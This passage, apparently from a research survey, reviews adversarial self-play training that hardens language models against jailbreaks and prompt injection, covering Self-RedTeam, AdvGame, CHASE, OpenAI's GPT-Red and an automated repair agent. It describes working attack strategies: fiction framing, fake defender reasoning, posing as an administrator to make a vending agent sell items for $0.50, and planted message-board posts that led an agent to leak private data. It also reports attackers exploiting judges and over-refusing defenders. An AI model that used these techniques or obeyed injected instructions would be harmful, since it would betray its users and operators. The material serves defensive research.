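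Adjustable embeddings have so far failed to replace text attacks in training against prompt injection. *SecPO* (2026) tested ten of them, inserted into each injection, as a substitute for compute-intensive text attacks. They were scattered through the text, grouped between two sentences, or placed at the end. None of six configurations on Llama 3.1 8B improved on ordinary DPO with a fixed set of text attacks, and the researchers went back to text for their other experiments. These results cover only one small model and one training objective. A possible explanation is that a model already represents a request's harmfulness internally, so perturbations can hide it as a jailbreak does, but shifting a few embeddings may teach the model little about where an instruction came from.

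## Training an attacker and a defender together

Adversarial training on text needs a steady supply of new attacks. One way to get them is to train a model to write attacks while the defender learns to resist them. Researchers describe this joint training as a two-player game, which lets them ask how the defender would behave once neither player could improve any further.

### The rules of the game

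The attacker usually moves first. It receives a seed, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. A judge then scores the exchange, and both players' rewards depend on the result.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. In each role, the model reasons privately before it writes. The defender is rewarded for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless prompts. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's ($R_A = -R_D$), so the game is zero-sum. The exceptions are small extra rewards for correct formatting and for attacks that stay harmful or harmless, like the seed prompts they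 are based on.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program freezes a copy of the current model and draws a batch of seeds, half of them harmful.
2. As the attacker, the model rewrites half of the harmful seeds and half of the harmless ones. The rest stay unchanged.
3. As the defender, the model answers all the prompts.
4. A judge labels whether each prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
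5. The program converts the labels into rewards and compares each reward with the average for the same role.
6. It adjusts the weights to make the better attacks and the better answers more likely, then starts again with the updated model.

A full run took two to four hours on four H200 chips.

### Why beating one attack is not enough

Suppose an attacker can use role play or translation, and a defender can guard against one or the other. The invented figures are the shares of attempts that succeed:

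| | Defender guards against role play | Defender guards against translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Role play** | 10% | 70% |
| **Translation** | 90% | 30% |

Training a defender only against role play lowers that attack's success rate to 10%, but an attacker who switches to translation then succeeds 90% of the time. If the developer retrains the defender against translation and it loses its protection against role play, role play succeeds 70% of the time. This cycle can repeat indefinitely.

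A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. At this game's equilibrium, the attacker uses each attack half the time, and the defender guards against role play with probability $q = 1/3$ and against translation otherwise. Role play then succeeds with probability $0.1q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.5$, and translation with probability $0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.5$. The attacker gains nothing by switching, but half of its attacks still succeed because neither of the defender's options stops both. If the defender could also refuse every request, it could reduce the success rate to zero.

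*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for keeping language model attackers and defenders from cycling through the same strategies. The method maintains a growing collection of each. It trains each new model against a mixture of earlier opponents, using a measure of diversity in meaning, and then recalculates how often to use each model. The resulting mixtures approximate an equilibrium. Most later systems keep only the current attacker and defender, which is simpler but protects less against forgetting.

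### A proof of safety and what it assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender answers every prompt safely. The reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and a refusal scores 0.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe answer. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's score $V$ at equilibrium is also −1. But a defender that refused everything would score at least 0 against the same attacker:

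$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \le -1 < 0 \le V(\pi_A^*, \pi_{\text{refuse}})$$

The defender could therefore gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The argument applies to a defender that gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. For a model that samples, the same reasoning shows only that the average reward on every prompt is at least 0. If safe answers score 1, unsafe answers score $-1$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers to a prompt is unsafe, this condition is $(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \ge 0$, so up to half of the answers to some prompt could be unsafe.

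The proof also assumes that the defender can refuse every prompt. In practice, Self-RedTeam penalises refusals of harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues interpret this penalty as a limit on which defenders are allowed, and write that the theorem still applies. But the limit rules out the defender that refuses everything, so the proof needs a different fallback. This could be a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, but such a defender would already have to recognise harmful prompts however they were disguised.

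One of the theorem's three further premises is that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say they don't guarantee. They point out that the defender's answers to its own attacker became almost entirely harmless. That is weak evidence of an equilibrium, because a defender can also do well against its current opponent in the middle of a cycle, as the one trained against role play does in the example.

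The theorem also assumes that the judge is right, since "safe" means only that the judge calls the answer safe. If the judge misses a kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for producing it, so the rewards push neither model to change. Self-RedTeam also lowered attack success according to judges not used in its training, so its gains are not limited to one judge's ratings. The theorem, however, requires a judge that is right about every prompt.

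The last premise is that the attacker can produce every attack. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites one prompt at a time. On Qwen2.5-14B, training cut PAIR's success rate from 22% to 11% of requests. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%.

### What a learning opponent adds

Liu and colleagues trained five versions of Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To find out whether the learning attacker mattered, they also trained defenders by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B, with the same added conversational training in both cases, the share of prompts that drew harmful answers was:

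| Test | Original model | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Ready-made HarmBench attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, a set of persona jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Self-RedTeam did better on three of the four tests, and both defenders answered about 96% of safe XSTest questions. More than a third of WildJailbreak's attacks still worked, so the result was far from the perfectly safe defender in the theorem.

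The attacker also used a wider range of tactics when the defender learned alongside it. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic appeared in more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attacks. This agrees with Tava's finding that a learning defender delays the loss of variety.

### Why the attacker should not want gibberish

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a zero-sum game rewards the wrong attacks. If an attack makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender has failed, so the attacker wins without exposing a safety failure. Their system, AdvGame, gives the attacker its own goal. On a harmful request, the defender should offer something safe and related, and the attacker should get the harmful help:

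| Answer to a harmful request | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if zero-sum | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | Low | High | High |
| Safe alternative | High | Low | Low |
| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |

The attacker tries to make the defender comply with harmful requests and withhold help on harmless ones. It wins by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

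AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe. Its judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one, and both models learn from these preferences with a loss similar to DPO's. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each answer separately, the training curves looked better but the defender did worse on independent tests, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the judge.

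AdvGame also has an equilibrium, and under idealised assumptions it is unique. But both players pay a penalty for drifting from their original models, so the best defender for a given prompt $x$ satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

With the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose reward is 1 lower than another's becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the better one. It never becomes impossible, so even this equilibrium does not guarantee safety.

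For Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues report the following shares of prompts or requests on which attacks succeeded. They ran PAIR, TAP and GCG afresh against each defender:

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

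AdvGame has a large lead except against GCG, whose unreadable strings Paulus and colleagues deliberately left out of the game. The defender still answered 81% of safe XSTest questions, compared with 82% before training. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were more mixed. The DAN attack's success rate fell only from 49% to 42%, and the model answered 70% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 99%.

Much of AdvGame's advantage does not depend on the attacker getting better at jailbreaking. When the attacker learned only the required output format, attacks on the Qwen defender succeeded 5.1% of the time on HarmBench and 16.6% on WildJailbreak, compared with 4.7% and 8.5% when it also learned to jailbreak. Even this weaker version did much better than Self-RedTeam in the same tests.

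### When one side always wins

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts. If every answer to an attack is unsafe, the rewards are equal and the defender learns nothing from that group. MART's defender had a similar problem with prompts that drew only unsafe answers.

Markasserithodi and colleagues ran into this problem in CHASE and added a second stage of training. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, started without jailbreak templates or examples. Its only instruction was to rewrite a request without changing the intent, so it had to discover strategies through the reward. The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, first trained with GRPO on about 800 direct harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. Its reward was 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on the quality of the refusal. After this stage, it refused 48% of the rewrites. The team then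 sampled many of the defender's answers to each rewrite, kept the best refusal, and fine-tuned the defender on these refusals together with ordinary helpful answers. When the defender never refused a rewrite, another model wrote the refusal.

One cycle of attack and repair cut the average StrongREJECT score on held-out attacks by 43%, and three cycles cut it by 76%. To test whether the attacker's discoveries mattered, Markasserithodi and colleagues ran one cycle of the same repair on prompts from PAIR instead. This defender resisted PAIR much better than CHASE's did, but its average score over the five attacks fell by only 29%. TAP, AutoDAN and the persuasion-based attack PAP remained largely effective against it. This is good evidence against training on PAIR alone, though another varied collection of attacks might have worked as well as CHASE's. Translation attacks became more effective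 on one of the two test sets, where their score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 in the first cycle and stayed above 0.1.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that if both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing new ones. Their Microsoft team therefore trains the attacker alone first. Their system, AdvGRPO, then alternates between the two models, updating one with GRPO for ten steps while the other stays frozen. Without the head start, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the final defender 32% of the time on average over three runs, compared with 22% with it. However, the runs without it varied too widely to show how large the benefit is.

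Training a model to attack improves its attacks far more than removing its safety training does. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B got GPT-4.1 to comply with 23% of AdvBench requests using a single prompt per request, with or without its safety training. After attack training, it succeeded on 79%.

### Attackers that settle on one story

AdvGRPO's attacker learned to present almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding randomness in the attacker's choice of words. In a test with GPT-4.1 as a fixed defender, the results were:

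| Attacker | Requests broken | Average embedding distance between attacks on the same request |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Bonus for randomness | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| Balanced updates that keep randomness steady | 83.8% | 0.30 |

With the bonus, the attacker presented some requests as part of a documentary or training course instead of a novel, but nearly every attack still hid the request inside an innocent fictional or professional project. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. With the balanced updates, the attacker kept using novels. Both remedies work on individual tokens, and an attacker can vary its wording widely without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, but they did not test this.

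The narrow attacks may have weakened the repair. After joint training with the 14-billion-parameter attacker, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 21% of WildJailbreak prompts, down from 86%. On DAN, whose persona prompts look quite different, the rate fell only from 39% to 24%.

### Defenders that refuse everything

A defender trained only on harmful prompts can win by refusing them all, so Self-RedTeam and AdvGame also have the attacker make harmless requests look suspicious. Private reasoning also reduced needless refusals. Self-RedTeam's version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 94% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts with private reasoning and only 53% without it.

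CHASE shows that a defender trained mostly against one kind of framing can learn to refuse harmless requests that use it. Its attacker relied heavily on fiction and role play, and after the first cycle its defender answered only 44% of safe XSTest questions and 8% of those about things that are harmless in a game or story. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50. It refused none of 100 ordinary prompts from the Alpaca collection, but its harmless training examples also came from Alpaca. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that refusing fictional framings is partly worthwhile because so many jailbreaks use them, though a developer whose users write fiction would probably disagree.

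*MAGIC* (2026) also trains separate attackers and defenders. In its tests on Llama 3.1 8B, joint training mainly reduced over-refusal. A defender trained alone answered 74% of safe XSTest questions, while two jointly trained versions answered 88% and 96%. But the defender trained alone let through fewer of WildJailbreak's attacks, 2.8% compared with 4.1% and 28.1%.

Differences in judging make it hard to tell which system refuses the fewest safe questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO's defender answered up to 96% of safe XSTest questions, and compare this with the 81% that Paulus and colleagues published for AdvGame. But the unmodified model scored 96% in the first set of tests and 82% in the second, so neither system lowered the score much.

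### Forgetting earlier attacks

A defender that adapts to the latest attacker may lose its resistance to earlier ones. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues kept earlier opponents in the training. AdvGame instead generates its training text with slowly changing averages of each model's past weights, so neither model reacts only to the other's latest change. Without this averaging, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the benefit of averaging to greater stability, but the result does not show how much of that benefit came from less forgetting.

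A more direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples from earlier safety training into the new data. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes replay in a system that works in separate rounds. In each round, three attack methods, including MAGIC, search for failures in the current model. The system tries several combinations of attacks and training methods on a small scale, then runs full training with the most promising ones and adjusts the data. It accepts a new model only if safety improves and neither instruction following nor the share of harmless requests answered falls more than three percentage points below the original model's. Because these limits are measured against the original model, small losses over several rounds cannot add up to more than three points on either measure.

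### Joint training compared with repeated rounds

These studies do not show that joint training beats repeated rounds of attack and repair on held-out attacks. Liu and colleagues compared joint training with training on fixed attacks, and Paulus and colleagues compared it with training against an attacker that did not improve. Both baselines are easier to beat than a procedure that collects new attacks after each repair. CHASE trains the attacker against a frozen defender and then repairs the defender, so it works in repeated rounds even though it is described as co-evolution. Its second and third cycles brought further large gains.

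How often training switches between the attacker and the defender may matter little. When Bullwinkel and colleagues switched after every step instead of every ten, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time on average, compared with 21.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. But ten steps is much shorter than a full round, so the result may not hold for longer turns.

Zheng and colleagues compared ReSI's rounds with MAGIC's joint training on three larger models. X-Teaming played no part in ReSI's training or selection. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which it succeeded, and the share of safe XSTest questions answered:

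| Model | X-Teaming: original | X-Teaming: MAGIC | X-Teaming: ReSI | XSTest: MAGIC | XSTest: ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 92.0% | 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 78.6% | 27.7% | 83.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 97.5% | 37.7% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

ReSI matched MAGIC on Qwen and did far better on the other two models. But ReSI used attacks from two other sources as well as MAGIC's, and it selected the best of several training runs. It also used some XSTest questions to select its models, which favours it in the last two columns. MAGIC's result on DeepSeek looks like a failed training run, since it barely improved resistance to HarmBench's plain requests either. With one run per model, the comparison favours ReSI as a whole system, but it doesn't separate the effect of working in rounds from the effect of using more kinds of attack.

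## GPT-Red, self-play at the scale of a production model

Most academic experiments with attackers and defenders that learn have used small open models. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker it had trained with roughly as much computation as a recent production model's reinforcement learning. GPT-Red mainly searches for prompt injections. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red but used its attacks to train the GPT-5.6 models, which came out the same month.

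### A forerunner with a fixed attacker

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to follow the instruction hierarchy. They define the hierarchy as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable responses. Let $R_0$ be all possible responses, and let $A_i$ be those that satisfy the $i$-th source of instructions, in the order system, developer, user, tool. The responses still acceptable after source $i$ are

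$$R_i = R_{i-1}\cap A_i$$

unless no response belongs to both sets, in which case $R_i = R_{i-1}$.

If the system message requires JSON output and the user asks for a list of cities, the model can satisfy both by giving the list in JSON. If the user instead asks for plain text only, no response can satisfy both, and the model should ignore the user's instruction.

Each training task has a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-priority message. A short program checks whether the defender's response obeys the high-priority instruction. The attacker is a model with fixed weights and no safety training. It tries messages on the current defender, reads the results, and submits one for the defender to train on.

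A defender could pass many of these tests by refusing whenever a password comes up, so the team added harmless requests that look forbidden. Without them, average robustness was slightly higher, 95.7% instead of 94.1%. But the score on over-refusal tests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related prompts fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

The team then paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bounty for successes. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, despite making more attempts per task. But when the team used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate climbed throughout the run, which showed that the model still had weaknesses a learning attacker could find. Guo and colleagues proposed training both sides at once, and suspected that doing this at scale might require rewards that a program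 can check.

### One editable piece of content

In GPT-Red's indirect injections, the attacker can change a single tool response or a few unprivileged files. It might replace one search result or alter a downloaded market report, but it can't edit the user's standing instructions or change how the search tool works. Its goals include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

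GPT-Red usually gets the user's latest message and the original content of the part it may edit. It can query the defender a limited number of times and sometimes receives a full record of the defender's actions and token probabilities. Few real attackers would know this much, so GPT-Red's success rates are not estimates of real-world risk.

Wallace and colleagues built most of the attack environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. They pause a task when a tool returns a result and let GPT-Red edit a marked section of that result. The tasks include web browsing, email and calendars, programming, and calls to functions that outside developers supply. In some, GPT-Red has to deliver the attack as an image, such as a receipt or an advertisement. An image that replaces a document the defender needs must keep the facts required for the task. OpenAI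 can turn new kinds of training tasks into attack environments in the same way.

The team also built environments for direct injections, based on the tasks in *IH-Challenge*, and for jailbreaks.

### Testing attacks before submitting one

GPT-Red writes an attack to a file and calls a tool that inserts the attack into the task and runs the defender. The tool returns the defender's actions and feedback from judges, and GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. It can also write code that generates attacks or tests many variants at once. In one run, it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly dividing the remaining possibilities into groups.

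Wallace and colleagues tested whether revising attacks helps. They gave an attacker with fixed weights the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The sequential attacker broke more of the *IH-Challenge* tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. PAIR had gained little from longer conversations, but this attacker may have gained more because it was a stronger model, received richer feedback or faced different tasks.

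### The self-play loop

GPT-Red and a group of defenders learn at the same time. Each round has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what it should achieve, and gives GPT-Red the permitted information.
3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
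4. Automated checks test whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
6. It rewards GPT-Red if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The two rewards in step 6 are usually not exact opposites. If an attack only disrupts the defender's work, the defender fails the task but GPT-Red does not achieve its goal. AdvGame separated the two players' aims for a similar reason. Requiring the defender to finish the task also discourages it from stopping whenever something looks suspicious.

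The validity checks use programs and language models. They can, for example, limit an attack's length or require it to match the format of a real tool response. Without these checks, GPT-Red could win by changing things that a real attacker could not control.

The attacker still scored some false wins in the direct-injection tasks, where breaking any stated rule could count as a success. In one case, the rules banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. In another, the attacker asked for data nested 50 levels deep, relying on the model to lose count of the brackets. Guo and colleagues had chosen simple tasks partly to prevent such tricks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that later tests used improved grading that removes ambiguities and is harder to exploit.

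GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained against earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. The team mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve skills such as following instructions. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published reinforcement-learning run for safety, but they don't give the number of chip-hours, so the compute used per attack is unknown.

### Trained attackers and varied defenders

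In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a defender against each of three kinds of attacker: a prompted model with fixed weights, one that could also query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up most robust on held-out tests of direct injection.

This is a harder comparison than the one Liu and colleagues made for Self-RedTeam, whose baseline was a fixed set of attacks, because an attacker that can query the defender adapts to it even if the attacker's weights stay the same. But the experiment did not include repeated rounds of repairing the defender and then retraining the attacker, so it doesn't settle whether the two models need to learn simultaneously.

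When only the attacker was trained, it did well against the defender it had trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on a few strategies. In self-play, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including early ones, so the attacker showed little sign of forgetting.

Self-play with a single defender still often led to mode collapse. The team addressed this by including many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, so that no single strategy would work on all of them. In a demonstration with nine fixed-weight defenders, the team took the attacks that had succeeded against each defender and replayed them on the other eight. The attacks often failed there, which suggests that the attacker had found weaknesses particular to each model.

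Transfer is only an indirect measure of variety, since an attack may fail on other targets just because it barely worked on its original one. The evidence that the final GPT-Red's attacks are varied is the team's own reading of them. Wallace and colleagues do not report a count of strategies or a score for variety, so GPT-Red's variety can't be compared with that of methods such as AutoPI.

### GPT-Red against human attackers

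OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a replica of a public contest from late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes the original contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios had one slot for the attacker's text, such as the body of an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer to the user. People succeeded in 8,648 attempts, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

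Wallace and colleagues report that in the replica, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender, and considerably better when it could query the defender. So some of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from testing its attacks first, and some from its training.

The 13% figure for humans seems to reflect how often individual attacks worked, since the paper describes the comparison in terms of average success rates. It can't be the share of scenarios that contestants broke as a group, because in the original contest they eventually broke at least 35% on every model. GPT-Red's lead over the best human efforts is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 84% and 13%. The settings may also have differed, because the contest ran most models with their reasoning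 turned off and added GPT-5.1 only in its final wave.

Wallace and colleagues also caution that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people at attacking models in general, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The contest supplied the scenarios and goals, so it tested only the ability to write attacks.

GPT-Red's best-known discovery, made by an early version, is that text imitating the defender's own reasoning can lead the defender to treat injected instructions as its own conclusions. OpenAI calls this a novel class of direct injection. But when Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, fake reasoning had the highest success rate, 4.3% over nearly 14,000 uses. People and GPT-Red seem to have found the same weakness independently, so the discovery is not clear evidence that GPT-Red finds what people miss.

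Two further tests went beyond the contest's scenarios. In one, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. In the other, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

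### What the repair did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, then tested the model on several kinds of material it had kept out of training:

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacks | The more successful half of a set of attacks; the weaker half went into training | GPT-Red | 50% to 89% resisted |
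| Held-out datasets | One dataset from each domain, such as web search | GPT-Red | 50% to 89% resisted |
| Agentic coding | The entire domain | GPT-Red | 50% to 89% resisted |
| Contest replica | The scenarios, with new attacks written against the finished model | GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections | The environments | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Contest attacks | The scenarios and the attacks | People | No real successes |

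The range of 50% to 89% covers the first three tests together, which are deliberately hard. The training carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar work, but up to half of the attacks in some of these sets still worked.

Resistance to fake-reasoning attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. These attacks came from a training run that specialised in the strategy. GPT-5.1 is several releases older and differs in much more than its exposure to GPT-Red, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new attacks. A closer comparison is with OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, failed one-sixth as often as that model on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection.

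GPT-Red's two results in the contest setting can't be compared directly, because 84% is the share of scenarios it broke and under 4% is the share of attempts that worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 3.77%. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 44% of the time at that rate, while at the 0.05% rate for direct injections, even 100 attempts would produce a success only about 5% of the time. These are not estimates for GPT-5.6, because real attempts are not independent and some scenarios are much harder than others.

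The sources also disagree about when the repairs began. The paper says that attacks from forerunners of GPT-Red entered production training as early as GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's web page gives GPT-5.3. The difference matters because robustness on an older, fixed set of injections delivered through connected services rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 97.1% for GPT-5.2. If the web page is right, training on these attacks can't explain that rise.

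OpenAI states that the training left all normal capabilities unaffected. It also reports testing specifically for over-refusal, and concludes that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. Neither the web page nor the paper includes scores to support these claims. Published figures for the forerunner show small losses. After training, GPT-5-Mini kept its scores in science and mathematics, but its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score also fell. GPT-5.6 is a different model with different training, so these losses may not apply to it.

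### Tests with other attackers

GPT-Red supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 and most of those used to test it, so any strategy that GPT-Red never tries would be missing from both sets. Testing in new scenarios can show whether the repair extends to other tasks, but not whether it extends to those missing strategies.

The contest's human attacks avoid this problem, but they are an easier test because people wrote them against models from 2025. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse, as TAP's prompts had. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a vulnerable open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

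Newer human attacks gave a less reassuring result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, using 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in early 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0%, averaged over scenarios. This is the best outside evidence on the repair, but it is not fully independent, because Gray Swan worked with OpenAI and OpenAI published the result. The contests also took place before GPT-5.6 came out, so attacks designed against it might succeed more often.

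For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI continued the same kind of adversarial training. The tests from both sources improved, but by different amounts:

| Test of indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red: successful attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan: at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Successful attempts fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's own test, while Gray Swan's rate fell about threefold. The different units explain little of the gap. If the 15 attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, Gray Swan's figures would be about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold drop. A defender trained repeatedly against one family of attackers might well show this pattern, though the two tests also use different scenarios. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the training may not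 account for all of the improvement.

Resistance to jailbreaks improved later than resistance to prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks, and images. In OpenAI's tests of multi-turn jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Astra did better, including against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had held out of training and that differed considerably from the training attackers. Half of the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests also came from a held-out attacker. OpenAI says it used new robustness training techniques for Astra, so these gains can't be credited to GPT-Red alone.

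GPT-5.6 Sol resisted more than 96% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, but another of OpenAI's tests exposed a weakness that those injections had not. An agent with a browsing task but no internet connection could reach a simulated message board, where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. OpenAI classes this as a test of unintended communication between agents, but the posts had no authority over the agent, so obeying them means falling for a prompt injection. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical failure rate.

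## AI agents that carry out the search or the repair

In systems such as MART and GPT-Red, people design the procedure, and models write the attacks, judge the answers and learn from the results. An agent can also plan the work, deciding what to test, what data to generate and how to train, then using the results to choose the next experiment. AUTORISE used a coding agent in this way to search for attacks. In 2026, several projects had agents carry out the repair as well, and Anthropic built a search agent that found more serious failures than its human testers did.

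### From one bad answer to a repaired model

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an Automated Alignment Agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It works in five stages:

1. **Describe the failure.** The target model receives the example and explains how the request led to the bad answer. This gives the first hypothesis, a category of requests that should cause the same failure.
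2. **Widen the search.** The agent proposes new categories, each of which changes the structure or topic of an earlier one in at most two ways. It can see how often the model failed in each earlier category and how often it was needlessly cautious.
3. **Write the cases.** For each category, a tool called Bloom writes 20 requests meant to cause the failure. Replacing the harmful parts gives 20 harmless counterparts.
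4. **Split the data.** About 70% goes to training, 20% to validation and 10% to a final test. The final test uses categories that differ clearly from the training categories.
5. **Fine-tune.** The agent runs supervised fine-tuning on a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights alone. It chooses the learning rate, the weight of each category and the share of ordinary data, then adjusts them after seeing the results.

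Ten rounds of the second and third stages produced 50 to 60 categories for each failure, or 2,000 to 2,400 requests. The agent then tried 30 training setups, aiming for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on general ability tests, and as few false alarms as possible.

Zhang and colleagues used A3 to repair sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to nested jailbreaks in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Most of the sycophancy cases were conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer. In the harmless counterparts, the model's first answer is wrong, so a model that never changes its answer fails them. For political bias, the model had to present opposing views on contested topics but answer factual questions without hedging. Nested jailbreaks combine several simple jailbreaks in one prompt.

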